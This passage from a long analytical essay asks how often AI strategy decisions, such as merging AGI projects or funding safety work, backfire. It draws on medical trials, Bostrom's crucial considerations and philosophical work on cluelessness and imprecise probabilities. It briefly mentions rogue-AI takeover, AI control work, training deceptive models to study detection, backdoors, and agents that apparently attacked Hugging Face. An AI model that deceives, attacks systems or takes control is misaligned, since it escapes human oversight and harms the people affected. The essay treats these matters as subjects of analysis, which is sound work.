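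The four decisions are also not independent. Amodei was Christiano's manager at OpenAI and persuaded him to go straight to feedback from real people. Both men advised Open Philanthropy when it made the OpenAI grant, and both lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Amodei later co-founded Anthropic, where Karnofsky argued for dropping the promise to pause. Three of the four decisions therefore came partly from the same small group. If its members share a mistaken belief, such as that being inside a leading AI company is better than being outside it, all three decisions could be wrong for the same reason.

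A complete register of AI strategy decisions could start with one funder's grants. Open Philanthropy planned to review its OpenAI grant informally every year and more thoroughly after three years. If a funder published such reviews for every AI grant it made in a given year, using questions fixed beforehand, readers could calculate how often the grants met their intermediate aims, though not how often they made the world better.

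## Arguments that the rate for AI is higher or lower

Neither trials nor past decisions give a wrong-sign rate for AI strategy. Someone who needs an estimate can start from a medical rate and adjust it for any relevant differences between medicine and AI strategy. There are serious arguments for adjusting it up and for adjusting it down.

### Long chains of cause and effect

Two things had to go right for the heart drugs in CAST to save lives. The drugs had to suppress extra heartbeats, and fewer extra beats had to mean fewer deaths. The benefit of merging AGI projects depends on five steps. The merger has to reduce competition, less competition has to slow the merged project down, its managers have to spend the extra time on safety, their work has to make the AI safer, and safer AI has to leave the world better off. Any of these steps could have the opposite effect. If the merger alarms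 China, for example, it could intensify the competition that its supporters want to reduce.

Suppose that each of *n* links reverses the effect with probability *p*, independently of the others. Two reversals cancel out, so the final sign is wrong only if the number of reversals is odd. To find the probability of that, score a link +1 if it works as expected and −1 if it reverses the effect. Its average score is (1 − *p*) − *p*, or 1 − 2*p*. Multiplying the scores of all the links gives the sign of the final effect, and because the links are independent, the average of that product is (1 − 2*p*)ⁿ. If *W* is the probability that the final sign is wrong, the same average is 1 − 2*W*. Therefore

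*W* = [1 − (1 − 2*p*)ⁿ] / 2.

| Chance that a link reverses the effect | 2 links | 5 links | 10 links | 20 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 5% | 9% | 17% |
| 5% | 10% | 20% | 33% | 44% |
| 10% | 18% | 34% | 45% | 49% |

With a 10% chance of reversal at each link, a five-link plan has the opposite of its intended effect 34% of the time, and a ten-link plan 45% of the time. If the gain and the loss are equally large, the expected value of the five-link plan is 33% of the hoped-for gain, and that of the ten-link plan is 11%.

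The number of links depends partly on how finely someone describes the plan. A critic who splits one link into two and gives each half the original 10% raises the estimate without any new evidence. Each half would need a rate of about 5.3% to leave the estimate unchanged. The formula is therefore only as accurate as the rate assigned to each link, and nobody has measured those rates for AI.

An action also usually works by several routes at once, which can make a reversal less likely. Suppose a policy has three independent routes of equal size, each with five links and a 10% chance of reversal per link. The chance that most of the routes have the wrong sign is 26%, compared with 34% for a single route. With five routes, it is 21%. But if one route matters more than all the others combined, its sign decides the result, and the chance of a wrong sign is again 34%. Routes can also share a link.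 Several of the merger's benefits depend on having careful people in charge of the merged project, so careless managers could reverse all of them together.

### Crucial considerations

A plan can also have the opposite of its intended effect because its supporters have overlooked something. *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* (Bostrom, 2014) describes a hiker who is working out how much water to carry when he notices that the magnet in his compass has come loose. The amount of water hardly matters if he is walking in the wrong direction. Bostrom calls such a discovery a crucial consideration, one that would overturn a person's conclusions about where to direct their efforts.

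Several crucial considerations can point in opposite directions, one after another. Bostrom's example is whether to fund nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and machines at the scale of molecules:

1. Fund it, because it could improve medicine, manufacturing and energy.
2. Don't fund it, because armies or terrorists could use it to make new weapons of mass destruction.
3. Fund it, because someone will develop it anyway, and responsible people should get there first.
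4. Don't add funding, because responsible people are already ahead, and more money would leave less time to prepare.
5. Start a large project immediately, because nobody will prepare seriously until one is under way, and a project that starts earlier takes longer.
6. Oppose the funding, because it would be better to develop superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) first, since that could remove the dangers of nanotechnology.
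7. Don't oppose the funding, because that would antagonise the scientists who could add safeguards.

Bostrom sees no reason to think the sequence ends there. If three more considerations remain and each has a 20% chance of reversing the verdict, the chain formula gives a 39% chance that the current verdict is wrong.

He thinks that such reversals are more common when people try to improve the very long-run future than when they pursue ordinary aims such as health or a career. Billions of people have pursued the ordinary aims and had feedback on what works, but nobody has experience of the far future. This is a reason to expect a higher wrong-sign rate in AI strategy than in medicine. A medical trial can also expose an error even if nobody has thought of the consideration that explains it, as the CAST investigators did just by counting deaths.

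But the nanotechnology example doesn't show how often verdicts flip, because Bostrom chose it to illustrate the problem. Later considerations may also be weaker than earlier ones, and he advises people to assume that a new argument changes an action's expected value by less than it first appears to. He still has views about whether many developments are good or bad overall. He favours international cooperation and faster progress on controlling AI, and he would like the leading AI project to be years ahead of the next one so that it has time to slow down near the end. That last view supports the merger. He finds it much harder to judge whether economic growth is good or bad in this sense.

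### Other people's reactions

AI companies have commercial reasons to invest in safety, since accidents bring lawsuits, regulation and bad publicity. A profit-seeking company would keep investing until another dollar spent on safety earned it no more than a dollar spent on making its AI more capable. If a charity pays for safety work the company was about to do, the company can spend its own money on something else, so the grant has little effect on safety even if the research is excellent.

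Successful safety work can also prevent incidents that would have served as warnings. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the previous month. An incident like that gives companies a reason to spend more on safety and governments a reason to intervene. If safety researchers prevent small incidents, companies and governments may do less, which could offset the benefit of preventing them.

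Suppose, with invented numbers, that without a safety programme there is a 40% chance of a serious but contained accident in the next few years. If it happens, governments act, and the later risk of catastrophe is 5%. If it doesn't, the later risk is 15%. The overall risk is

0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 15% = 11%.

If the programme halves the chance of the early accident and does nothing else, the overall risk rises to 13%. To keep the overall risk from rising, the programme would also have to cut the later risk directly by about 15%. The argument applies only while AI systems are too weak to take over, because once they can, a failure may itself be the catastrophe. It also leaves out work that doesn't hide warnings, such as developing ways to verify that countries are keeping to a treaty.

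Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue more generally in *AI Safety* that if an AI disaster is certain, safety measures that postpone it until AI is more powerful make it worse. They compare this to a rock climber who is certain to fall and who asks for chalk when she is four feet up. The chalk would improve her grip, so she would fall from higher up and hurt herself more. They say this doesn't count against sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't become more dangerous over time. If they are right, AI safety measures can backfire in a way that routine medical hygiene can't.

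The weakest premise is that a disaster is certain. If safety measures would make the first disaster three times as bad, they still reduce the expected damage as long as they lower the chance of ever having one below a third. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve fast enough, because it depends on fallible people such as regulators and programmers, and because near-perfect safety requires fine control, whereas a powerful system can do damage almost at random. These are good reasons to expect some failures, but not to be certain of one that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths, which is how they define a failure.

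They also consider the reply that a larger first failure might teach people more. The argument about warnings assumes that small failures teach people enough to prevent large ones. Whether preventing small accidents is worthwhile therefore depends on how much people learn from accidents of different sizes, and they may learn very little. A commenter on Wei Dai's *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), a forum post discussed below, pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident with the company's chatbot Grok. If governments ignore warnings, no useful warning is lost by preventing the incidents that produce them.

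Opponents also react to AI strategy decisions, and Karnofsky observes that some coalition in AI always wants the opposite. This opposition sets a minimum for the wrong-sign rate, whichever side is right. Suppose that 100 groups campaign to centralise AI development, 60 campaign against it, and each moves policy slightly in the direction it wants. Centralisation is either good or bad overall, so everyone on one side is doing harm. The wrong-sign rate among the 160 groups is 38% if the smaller side is mistaken and 63% if the larger side is.

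No such minimum exists in global health, where almost everyone shares the same goal, or in AI work that nobody opposes. Where the two sides are evenly matched, their efforts may cancel out, wasting money without changing the outcome.

### Conflicting goals

Coalitions form around centralising AI development because it reduces one danger and increases another. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now runs the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, told 80,000 Hours that people who worry about losing control of AI often want fewer developers, because a few can coordinate more easily and are easier for an outside body to regulate. But if they succeed, a very small number of people will control an extremely powerful technology, and she thinks history shows this usually ends badly for everyone else.

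Wiblin replied that the right policy depends on which danger is greater, and that equally well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control anywhere from 0.1% to 50%. As an invented example, suppose a merger would halve that chance but add 3 percentage points to the risk of an equally bad seizure of power. For someone who starts at 50%, the merger cuts the total risk by 22 points. For someone who starts at 0.1%, it adds almost 3 points. The break-even point is 6%, so well-informed people could disagree about whether the merger reduces the total risk.

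Toner doesn't conclude that everyone should have access to the most powerful AI, and she describes her own view as the more pessimistic one, because neither extreme looks safe to her. She recommends measures that would be useful in either case:

- more disclosure by AI companies;
- more technical expertise in government;
- better defences against cyberattacks and biological attacks;
- more research into how AI systems work.

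Wiblin thinks most technical safety research helps with one danger without worsening the other. For example, a method for finding hidden goals in a model could reveal both a goal that emerged by accident in training and one that somebody planted to seize power.

The conflict is therefore a better reason to expect a high wrong-sign rate for centralising policies than for technical research. Karnofsky separates the two less sharply. He told 80,000 Hours that most things that affect policy move it towards or away from centralisation, and so have a close to 50% chance of doing harm. Even alignment research influences policy, because it affects how solvable the problem looks. Technical research therefore has an uncertain side effect, but a researcher can still expect the direct benefit to be larger.

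Safety goals can also conflict over timing. Wei Dai calls a safety problem "legible" if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and "illegible" if it is obscure or easy to overlook. Leaders are unlikely to release an AI system while it has a legible problem, but they may well release one with illegible problems. Solving the legible problems therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time to solve the others. On this view, solving a legible problem may do harm, and making an illegible problem legible is almost as valuable as solving it.

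Suppose a visible flaw adds 2 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe and a hidden one adds 10, and each year of research before release reduces the hidden flaw's risk by 1 point. Fixing the visible flaw removes 2 points. If the fix brings the release forward by three years, the loss of those years of research adds 3 points, so the total risk rises by 1 point.

Several commenters disputed the assumption that leaders wait for visible problems to be solved. If companies would have released the system anyway, fixing the flaw removes 2 points of risk without changing the release date. Another commenter was suspicious of any argument that people should avoid an obvious improvement because others will respond badly to it. Wei Dai answered that researchers who make AI more capable could defend their work in the same way, by trusting others to keep it safe. Wei Dai also attributes to Christiano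 the reply that visible problems sometimes have to be solved first, because people may need to learn how to align today's models before they can align models whose work is too complex to check.

The size of this effect depends on how willing companies are to delay a release, and that can change. The argument is weak when companies release models with known faults, and stronger when regulators or customers make them wait.

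### Larger gains on neglected problems

Trials often compare a treatment with care that already works reasonably well, as when researchers compared knee surgery with physical therapy. The difference between the two may be small, which makes its direction hard to predict. Researchers also tend to test the practices they doubt. In AI safety, by contrast, often nobody would work on the problem without the new project, and the first serious attempt may achieve a lot.

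The adviser who expected a merger to cut the risk of catastrophe by 2 points had a 32% chance of being wrong about the sign. If she had expected a cut of 8 points with the same error, that chance would have been only 3%.

Karnofsky gave 80,000 Hours a list of 39 projects he would like to see, many of which seem to offer gains of this kind. They include training deceptive models so that researchers can learn how to detect deception, and preventing backdoors, which are hidden features that let an attacker control a model. He stresses that much of this work now has measurable results.

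Yet Karnofsky also thinks the long-run odds for such work are close to even. The two views are compatible, because a project can have a large and obvious effect on its immediate target and an unclear effect on everything else. Researchers who learn to detect deception will know they have succeeded without knowing whether their success makes a company overconfident. A larger effect lowers the adviser's chance of getting the sign wrong only if her uncertainty grows more slowly than the effect. If she is four times as uncertain about the larger cut, that chance is still 32%.

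Neglect may be a bad sign, because other people may have considered the project and decided that it would do harm. In that case, the person who goes ahead is the one who judged it most favourably. This is less of a worry for problems that hardly anyone has examined, and the field is young enough to have many of those.

### Changing course

A government that merges its AI projects could change the terms later or split the projects up again. The reversal rate from medicine comes from trials that compare fixed treatments, so it may overstate the danger if people notice their mistakes in time to correct them.

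Suppose that a policy has a 40% chance of a wrong sign, and that its gain or loss builds up evenly over ten years, reaching a total of 1 either way. Without a review, its expected value is 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.20. Now suppose that the government reviews the policy after five years and cancels 60% of harmful policies, along with 10% of good ones. A good policy is then worth 0.95 on average and a harmful one −0.70, so the expected value is

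0.6 × 0.95 − 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.29.

The review raises the value of the policy by almost half, but the wrong-sign rate stays at 40%, because a harmful policy that lasts five years has still done harm. Revision mainly limits the size of the losses. It reduces the number of wrong signs only if the government replaces the policy with a better one and the later gains outweigh the earlier damage.

The review also has to distinguish good policies from bad ones. If it cancels half of the good ones and half of the bad ones, the expected value falls to 0.15, which is worse than having no review. AI strategy provides little of the feedback a useful review needs, and governments may change course for other reasons, such as an election or pressure from industry. Some decisions are hard to undo. People paid to work on a programme tend to defend it, and the staff and secrets of a merged AGI project might be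 impossible to separate again.

Toner favours preparing for several possible futures, with different policies ready and enough information to tell which one is happening. She points to nuclear weapons, where a major treaty and a large monitoring system reduced the danger without a complete plan from the start. Karnofsky is sceptical of this approach when it means giving governments new powers to use later. He argues that creating an option isn't neutral, because nobody knows who will be in office then or what they will want. A government could use a power to halt AI training to stop a reckless company or to help a president's allies against their competitors.

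Both are right, but about different measures. Better information helps anyone who wants to correct a mistake and is unlikely to do much harm itself, but the value of a new power depends on the people who will hold it.

### Work that has no effect

If most AI safety work makes no difference, as Wiblin expects, few projects do harm, for the same reason that few do good.

The chain formula assumes that every link either works or reverses the effect, but a link can also break. Suppose that each of five links works with probability 60%, breaks with probability 30% and reverses the effect with probability 10%. The chance that none breaks is 0.7⁵, or 17%. The possible results are then:

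| Final result | Probability |
|---|---|
| The action helps | 10% |
| The action has no effect | 83% |
| The action does harm | 7% |

The wrong-sign rate is now 7% instead of 34%. But a trial that counted reversals the way the medical reviews do would report 90%, because it would include cases with no effect. AI strategy could therefore have a much higher reversal rate than medicine but a lower rate of harm. People who argue that AI is worse than medicine and people who argue that it is better may both be right, if the first group is counting failures and the second is counting harm.

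In this example, the action has little expected value despite its low rate of harm. If the possible harm is as large as the hoped-for gain, the action is worth only 3% of that gain, compared with 33% if no link can break. These figures exclude money and staff time, so even a cheap project could have a negative expected value.

An effective security measure can make little difference if only some companies adopt it. Karnofsky imagines ten AI companies with equally capable models, three of which protect their models perfectly against theft. A hostile state can steal from one of the other seven, so the public is hardly any safer. Protecting only three companies' models against sabotage is more useful, because those models are still valuable even if an attacker has planted backdoors in the other seven companies' models. A funder could use this distinction to avoid some projects that achieve little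 until every company takes part.

### Many projects at once

A funder with many projects can expect some of the errors to cancel out. In the earlier example, 10,000 equal and independent projects, each 51% likely to help, had about a 98% chance of doing good overall. If each project scores +1 for helping and −1 for doing harm, the average score is 0.02 and the expected total is 200. The standard deviation of the total is about √10,000, or 100, so the expected total is two standard deviations above zero, which gives the 98% figure.

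Now suppose that the scores of any two projects have a correlation *r* of 0.01. The variance of the total for *N* projects becomes approximately

*N*[1 + (*N* − 1)*r*] = 10,000 × 100.99,

and the standard deviation rises from 100 to about 1,005. The expected total is still 200, but that is now only 0.2 standard deviations above zero. If the total follows a bell curve, the chance that it is positive falls to about 58%. The 10,000 projects provide only as much averaging as 99 independent ones would.

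| Chance that each project helps | Independent | Correlation of 0.01 | Correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 98% | 58% | 53% |
| 60% | Over 99.9% | 98% | 74% |

A small effect from one shared assumption is enough to produce a correlation of 0.01. Suppose that every project relies on the same assumption, which has a 50% chance of being true. Each project has a 56% chance of helping if the assumption is true and a 46% chance if it is false. The average chance of helping is still 51%, and the correlation between projects is 0.01. With 10,000 projects, the total is almost certain to be positive if the assumption is true and negative if it is false. The chance that the projects help overall is therefore 50%, even lower than the bell curve implies.

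AI safety may well have shared assumptions of this kind. Toner told 80,000 Hours that the field needs people who take the risks seriously but come from outside her and Wiblin's social circle, because that circle contributes to groupthink. Wiblin gave the example that in the 2000s, many people expected AI to improve itself very quickly without much computing power, which would concentrate power whatever anyone did. He thinks fewer people believe this now, but that ideas based on it remain in people's thinking about the problem.

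A funder can reduce the correlation between projects' errors by backing people who disagree with one another. Karnofsky notes that some errors may even be negatively correlated, so that one project tends to help when another does harm. But if one grantee campaigns for centralisation and another against it, their successes cancel out as well as their mistakes.

Averaging also protects only a funder who backs thousands of projects of similar size, since each project still has a 49% chance of doing harm. A merger of AGI projects could easily matter more than all of those projects together, and then the merger would determine whether the total effect was good or bad.

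### Why an informed estimate shouldn't exceed 50%

The chain formula approaches 50% as the number of links grows, but never passes it as long as each link is more likely to work than to reverse the effect. A more general reason to treat 50% as a ceiling is that people who know their judgments are wrong more often than right can reverse them. If a legislator learned that she was wrong about the direction of AI policies 60% of the time, she could do the opposite of what she felt inclined to do on each policy, and she would then be right 60% of the time.

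This limits how much the arguments for a higher rate can add. Someone who starts with a 34% chance of a wrong sign and finds all of them convincing can raise it to at most 50%. If the possible gain and loss are equal in size, that 16-point increase still reduces the action's expected value from 32% of its hoped-for gain to zero.

The ceiling also explains why Karnofsky expects the odds to approach "50+ε%" from above. If he expected new considerations to make an action more likely to do harm than good, he would already have a reason not to take it. By the same reasoning, someone who says 60% today but expects to say 51% after further thought should say 51% now.

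The 50% ceiling applies to what a person should believe about their own judgment, so a field's actual record can be worse. The physician who spread typhoid didn't know he was harming patients, so he had no reason to reverse his practice. A field can likewise stay above 50% if its feedback is misleading or if companies with a stake in the outcome steer it towards harmful policies.

Reversing a judgment also doesn't always mean doing the opposite. Most random changes to a working computer program make it worse, but that gives a programmer no reason to think the opposite changes would improve it, so the programmer should leave it alone.

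Acting can be worthwhile even for people who are wrong more than half the time, because the gains can be larger than the losses. For example, an action with a 60% chance of losing 1 and a 40% chance of gaining 3 has an expected value of 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1, or 0.6. Someone who avoided every such action would be right more often about whether actions help or harm, but would give up most of the benefit.

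## Arguments that no rate can be estimated

Adjusting a medical rate for AI strategy makes sense only if there is a probability for the adjusted rate to estimate. Some philosophers deny that there is, and they would reject Karnofsky's 51/49 along with the medical figures. They argue that there is no frequency to use because nobody has scored the final outcome of an AI strategy decision. They add that any probability a person chose instead would be arbitrary, and that nobody has thought of many of the consequences that determine whether a decision does more good than harm.

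### Nobody has scored a final outcome

Informed people still disagree about whether the best-known AI decisions of the past decade helped. Because none of these decisions has been scored as helping or hurting, the record is compatible with any wrong-sign rate from 0% to 100%. A true rate may still exist. If each choice would lead to one definite future, some choices make things better and others worse, even if nobody ever finds out which.

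People also estimate probabilities for things that have never happened. An engineer can estimate how likely a new rocket is to fail before its first launch because she has tested its valves and pumps. The merger's supporters have no comparable tests of the steps by which it is supposed to work. For example, nobody knows how often less competition leads developers to spend more on safety. The missing record of final outcomes would matter less if someone had measured those steps.

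Researchers could also eventually score the merger if "better" meant better over the next 20 years, although they would still have to estimate what would have happened without it. The objection is strongest when the goal is to improve the whole future.

### Effects that cancel and effects that don't

Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, retells a priest's story about a boy named Johann Kühberger, who rescued another boy, said to be Adolf Hitler, from drowning in the Danube. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that this kind of problem is everywhere, because anyone who judges actions by their consequences must count all of them, and almost all lie in a future nobody can foresee. Such a person is therefore clueless about which action is best.

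Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), shows how even a trivial act can have large effects. Someone who helps an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds. This can change when a couple conceives, and so which child they have, and that child's life affects many others. These effects don't fade over time or add up to almost nothing. If an act has 10,000 independent effects of equal size, each as likely to be good as bad, the total will typically be about 100 times the size of a single effect. Greaves concludes that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that one act will turn out better than another when all effects are counted. Karnofsky reached the same view about bed nets.

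Greaves doesn't think this should trouble anyone deciding what to do. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a dictator, there is an equally plausible story in which walking past her does. The two stories cancel out in the expected value, so only the foreseeable effects matter. Greaves calls this kind of uncertainty simple cluelessness.

Lenman rejects this solution because it relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities deserve equal probability when the evidence doesn't favour any of them. The rule can contradict itself. If someone is about to take an unknown book from a shelf, the chance that its cover is red is one half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but one tenth if they are ten colours. Greaves replies that this contradiction rules out only an unrestricted version of the principle. Interpreting a medical trial also requires a starting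 assumption about how likely the treatment was to work, and that assumption is often a form of indifference, so someone who rejected all such reasoning would have trouble learning from trials. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction fails and that the problem is worse than she believes.

Greaves does see a problem where the considerations on each side differ in kind. Bed nets save children, which may increase the population. But parents who expect their children to survive may have fewer, which could offset or reverse the increase. A larger population may strain the environment, or it may produce more inventions. Because these arguments differ in kind, there is no reason to give them equal weight, and there is no agreed way to weigh them. She calls this complex cluelessness. The merger is a similar case, because there is no reason to give equal weight to the argument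 that it would reduce racing and the argument that it would make a coup easier.

### A range of probabilities

Greaves and Mogensen both consider describing such a state of mind with a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose the evidence tells the legislator only that the chance of a good effect, *q*, lies between 0.4 and 0.6. If the possible gain and loss both equal *G*, the expected value of merging is

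*qG* − (1 − *q*)*G* = (2*q* − 1)*G*,

which runs from −0.2*G* to +0.2*G*.

She then needs a rule for choosing when she has a range of probabilities. Under a common rule called maximality, she may choose an option unless another has a higher expected value at every probability in the range. Merging is better than not merging at 0.6 and worse at 0.4, so she may do either.

| Option, compared with not merging | Expected value at *q* = 0.4 | Expected value at *q* = 0.6 | Verdict under maximality |
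|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | −0.20*G* | +0.20*G* | Either choice is permissible |
| Merge, with a certain extra benefit of 0.05*G* | −0.15*G* | +0.25*G* | Either choice is permissible |
| Merge, at a certain cost of 0.25*G* | −0.45*G* | −0.05*G* | Don't merge |

The second row shows how a range differs from a 50% probability. At exactly 50%, merging and not merging are tied, so any small extra benefit would decide between them, but with a range it would not. The third row shows that a range can still clearly favor one option when the possible losses are large enough.

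Mogensen applies maximality to a choice between two charities. One spends an average of about $7,500 to grant a wish to a seriously ill child. The other distributes bed nets and, by the estimate he cites, saves a young child's life for about $4,500. He argues that a donor who cares only about the total good may give to either, because the charities' long-run effects are very uncertain and even a tiny difference in the risk of human extinction could outweigh the lives saved. He expects that maximality would not require the donor to favor projects aimed at the far future either, including work on AI risk, since there is little evidence that they achieve their aims.

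Other rules lead to different choices. Under one, people choose the option whose worst expected value is highest. The legislator would then reject the merger, since −0.2*G* is worse than zero. Mogensen thinks rationality can't require such pessimism. Herlitz (2019) argues in *Cluelessness and rational choice* that effective altruists, who try to do the most good they can with their resources, should accept that their views only partly determine what to do.

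The conclusion also depends on how wide the range of probabilities is. Mogensen concedes that he can't prove a rational person's range must be wide enough for his argument to work, and says he relies largely on intuition. He is inclined to believe the usual recommendations of effective altruists, but he lacks a decision theory that supports them without understating the uncertainty.

### Consequences nobody has thought of

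Anthony DiGiovanni's post *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025) gives another reason for wide ranges. People are unaware of many possible outcomes and understand the others only vaguely. For example, "misaligned AI takes over" covers many possible worlds, some much worse than others. Without knowing which to expect, a person can't say precisely how bad a takeover would be.

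To cover outcomes that nobody has thought of, a person can add a "catch-all" hypothesis that "something else happens". *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) cites the philosopher Joe Roussos for the argument that people who are aware they haven't thought of every outcome should have very imprecise probabilities, because no principle determines how much probability the catch-all deserves.

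Suppose the merger has a 70% chance of doing good if the legislator has thought of everything important, and somewhere between a 20% and 80% chance if she hasn't. If there is a 20% chance that she has missed something important, the merger's overall chance of doing good is between 60% and 72%, and merging still looks good. If there is a 50% chance, the range is 45% to 75%, and maximality permits either choice. The verdict changes when the chance that she has missed something important reaches 40%, and she has little basis for saying whether it is above or below that.

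She could try to use the considerations she already knows to estimate what she has missed, but DiGiovanni warns that they are not a random sample. People discover considerations through their interests, chance conversations and communities, so safety researchers may find some kinds of argument much more often than others.

DiGiovanni's main example is work on AI control, which aims to prevent AI systems from doing harm even if they have bad goals. He divides the long-run future into four possibilities, estimates how the work would change the probability of each, and multiplies each change by the value of that future. The table shows two sets of numbers that he considers plausible.

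| Who shapes the long-run future | Change in probability | Value, first set | Value, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rogue AI | −2.0 points | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Benevolent people | +1.0 point | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Malevolent people | +0.1 point | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Anyone or anything else | +0.9 point | 0 | 0 |
| **Net effect of the work** | | **+0.0058** | **−0.0122** |

In both sets, the work makes a takeover by a rogue AI less likely. In the second set it still does harm, because a future run by people is worth less than one run by the AI. Karnofsky has raised this possibility, though many readers will find it implausible. In an interview excerpt that *Quotes* reproduces, he wonders whether imperfectly aligned AIs might turn out better than humans, and whether alignment might keep unsophisticated humans in charge forever.

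The sign of the work's net effect can change even if human control is much better than control by a rogue AI. In another pair of estimates, a future run by benevolent people is worth six times as much as one run by a rogue AI, and the work lowers the probability of a rogue AI future by 0.2 percentage points. The net effect is +0.0010 if all of that probability goes to benevolent people, but −0.0003 if only a fifth does and the rest goes to other bad futures.

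DiGiovanni calls his ranges wild guesses, so the example shows only that the sign of the work's net effect is unsettled for someone who accepts them. Taking the midpoint of every range gives a net effect of about +0.0019, which would favour the work. DiGiovanni would reply that the evidence gives no reason to prefer the midpoints.

### What a rate from trials would have to add

Suppose, with invented numbers, that trials in other fields show confident judgments to have the right sign 80% of the time. The legislator's own range for the merger is still 40% to 60%. Let *m* be the probability that AI strategy judgments are as reliable as those in the trials. If they aren't, she returns to her own range. Her overall probability of a good effect is then

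*m* × 80% + (1 − *m*) × (40% to 60%).

| Probability that the trial rate applies | Overall chance of a good effect | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% to 60% | −0.20*G* to +0.20*G* |
| 25% | 50% to 65% | 0 to +0.30*G* |
| 50% | 60% to 70% | +0.20*G* to +0.40*G* |
| Anywhere from 0% to 50% | 40% to 70% | −0.20*G* to +0.40*G* |

If she is more than 25% confident that the trial rate applies, she should merge. If she can say only that her confidence is between 0% and 50%, the trials have raised the top of her range but not the bottom, so maximality still permits either choice. More trials would make the 80% figure more precise, but she still wouldn't know how well it applies to AI.

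DiGiovanni (2026) anticipates this use of past cases in *Cluelessness*, which summarizes his argument and replies to critics. He argues that requiring beliefs about a new decision to match the frequencies in some reference class only reopens the dispute about whether precise beliefs are justified. By his standards, any single value of *m* would be arbitrary, so the narrower range would be too.

The trials are also too short to measure long-term effects. Suppose the 80% applies to the merger's effects over ten years, which are worth a gain or loss of 1. The later effects are worth a gain or loss of 10, and the chance that they are good is between 40% and 60%. The first ten years have an expected value of +0.6, but the later effects add anything from −2 to +2, so the total is between −1.4 and +2.6. The trials could settle whether the total is positive only if the low end of the 40% to 60% range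 rose above 47%, and a ten-year trial can't justify raising it.

This is a strong objection to treating a medical rate as an estimate for AI, but a weaker one to using that rate as a starting point, because a range has arbitrary features too. The legislator may vote either way if the lower end of her range is 49%, but must support the merger if it is 51%, and the evidence is unlikely to distinguish between those two ranges. Mogensen recognises the difficulty and mentions a model in which a probability can partly belong to the range. This makes the range's limits less sharp but does not determine where they should be.

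A base rate can also justify a precise probability when someone knows how the new case was selected from the class. Mogensen describes a coin taken at random from an urn in which every coin biased towards one side is matched by one equally biased towards the other. A person who knows nothing else about the coin should assign each side a probability of exactly one half. Similarly, someone who picked an established medical practice at random from those that trials had tested could use the reversal rate directly. Nobody picked AI strategy at random from a set of fields, so the legislator lacks the knowledge of random selection that justifies a precise probability in the urn case.

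Research might give her some of it. DiGiovanni suggests testing forecasting methods in fields where people have discovered sign-changing considerations at different rates. If some methods remained accurate in the fields with higher rates, that would be evidence for trusting them a little further. Applying the results to AI would still mean extrapolating beyond those fields, but the size of the adjustment would have some support.

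### A best guess

The legislator has to vote, and abstaining has consequences too. Several of DiGiovanni's critics argue that the legislator should therefore settle on a probability and act on it. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, compares the situation to being forced to bet at gunpoint, where people should still choose as well as they can, however little they know.

DiGiovanni answers that being forced to choose doesn't create a reason to prefer one option. He is right that urgency isn't evidence. But maximality permits both options, so the legislator may still follow her best guess. He grants that his view may make no difference to how someone who works on AI risk behaves. His view matters when there are other reasons to choose. If the merger's long-run effects give no guidance, the legislator can decide on the basis of honesty, compassion or her duties to constituents, which his argument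 doesn't affect.

Critics also claim that people who use precise probabilities make better decisions. Mogensen presents one argument, taken from the philosopher Adam Elga, in which a person is offered two bets in succession. The first pays $15 if an event doesn't happen and loses $10 if it does. The second pays $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. Suppose the person's probability for the event runs from 30% to 70%. The expected value of each bet then runs from −$2.50 to +$7.50, so under maximality she may decline both and give up the certain $5. A person with any single probability would take at least one of them.

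The example counts against using maximality one step at a time. The argument can show that the legislator ought to have a probability, but not which one. Someone who gives the merger a 45% chance of doing good and someone who gives it 55% would both handle the bets sensibly, but with equal stakes they would vote in opposite ways.

That requires her guesses to be better than chance. The critic Lewis points out that people do better than chance on hard geopolitical questions, and thinks similar reasoning should work for choosing actions. The long-range forecasts that Tetlock and colleagues scored give this some support, since experts on nuclear weapons did fairly well over 25 years. But the AI researchers whom Wen and colleagues tested did no better than chance at choosing between two methods, a much narrower problem than deciding on a merger.

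DiGiovanni also doubts that such records carry over to the far future. A strategist's intuitions may follow her biases instead of the truth, and he sees no clear way to weigh that possibility against success at shorter forecasts. His doubt means that trusting a best guess about the far future requires an assumption that no forecasting record has tested, but not that best guesses are useless. The reply is much stronger for effects that will appear within a few years, because the legislator can test her guesses about them.

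DiGiovanni's first premise requires a reason to expect that a better-informed version of ourselves would prefer one action. *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument*, an entry in a forum competition, argues that a person can form that expectation without adding up the consequences. A patient does something similar when she follows a good doctor's advice without understanding the drug. But she can check the doctor's training and record, whereas the legislator knows of no adviser with a record of improving the long-run future.

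### Whether unknown effects balance out

Soares and the philosopher William MacAskill give versions of a simpler reply. If nobody knows whether an action's unknown effects are good or bad, those effects cancel out in expectation, and people can decide based on the effects they understand. This works for Greaves's example of the old lady, where each story has an equally plausible opposite.

DiGiovanni argues that it fails once people start discovering new considerations. He imagines someone who campaigns for the welfare of digital minds, meaning AI systems that might be able to suffer, and then realises that the campaign could help misaligned AIs take over by making people sympathise with them. She could defensibly expect more unknown harms, because she missed this one, or fewer, because she has now found it, and nothing requires these two reasons to balance exactly.

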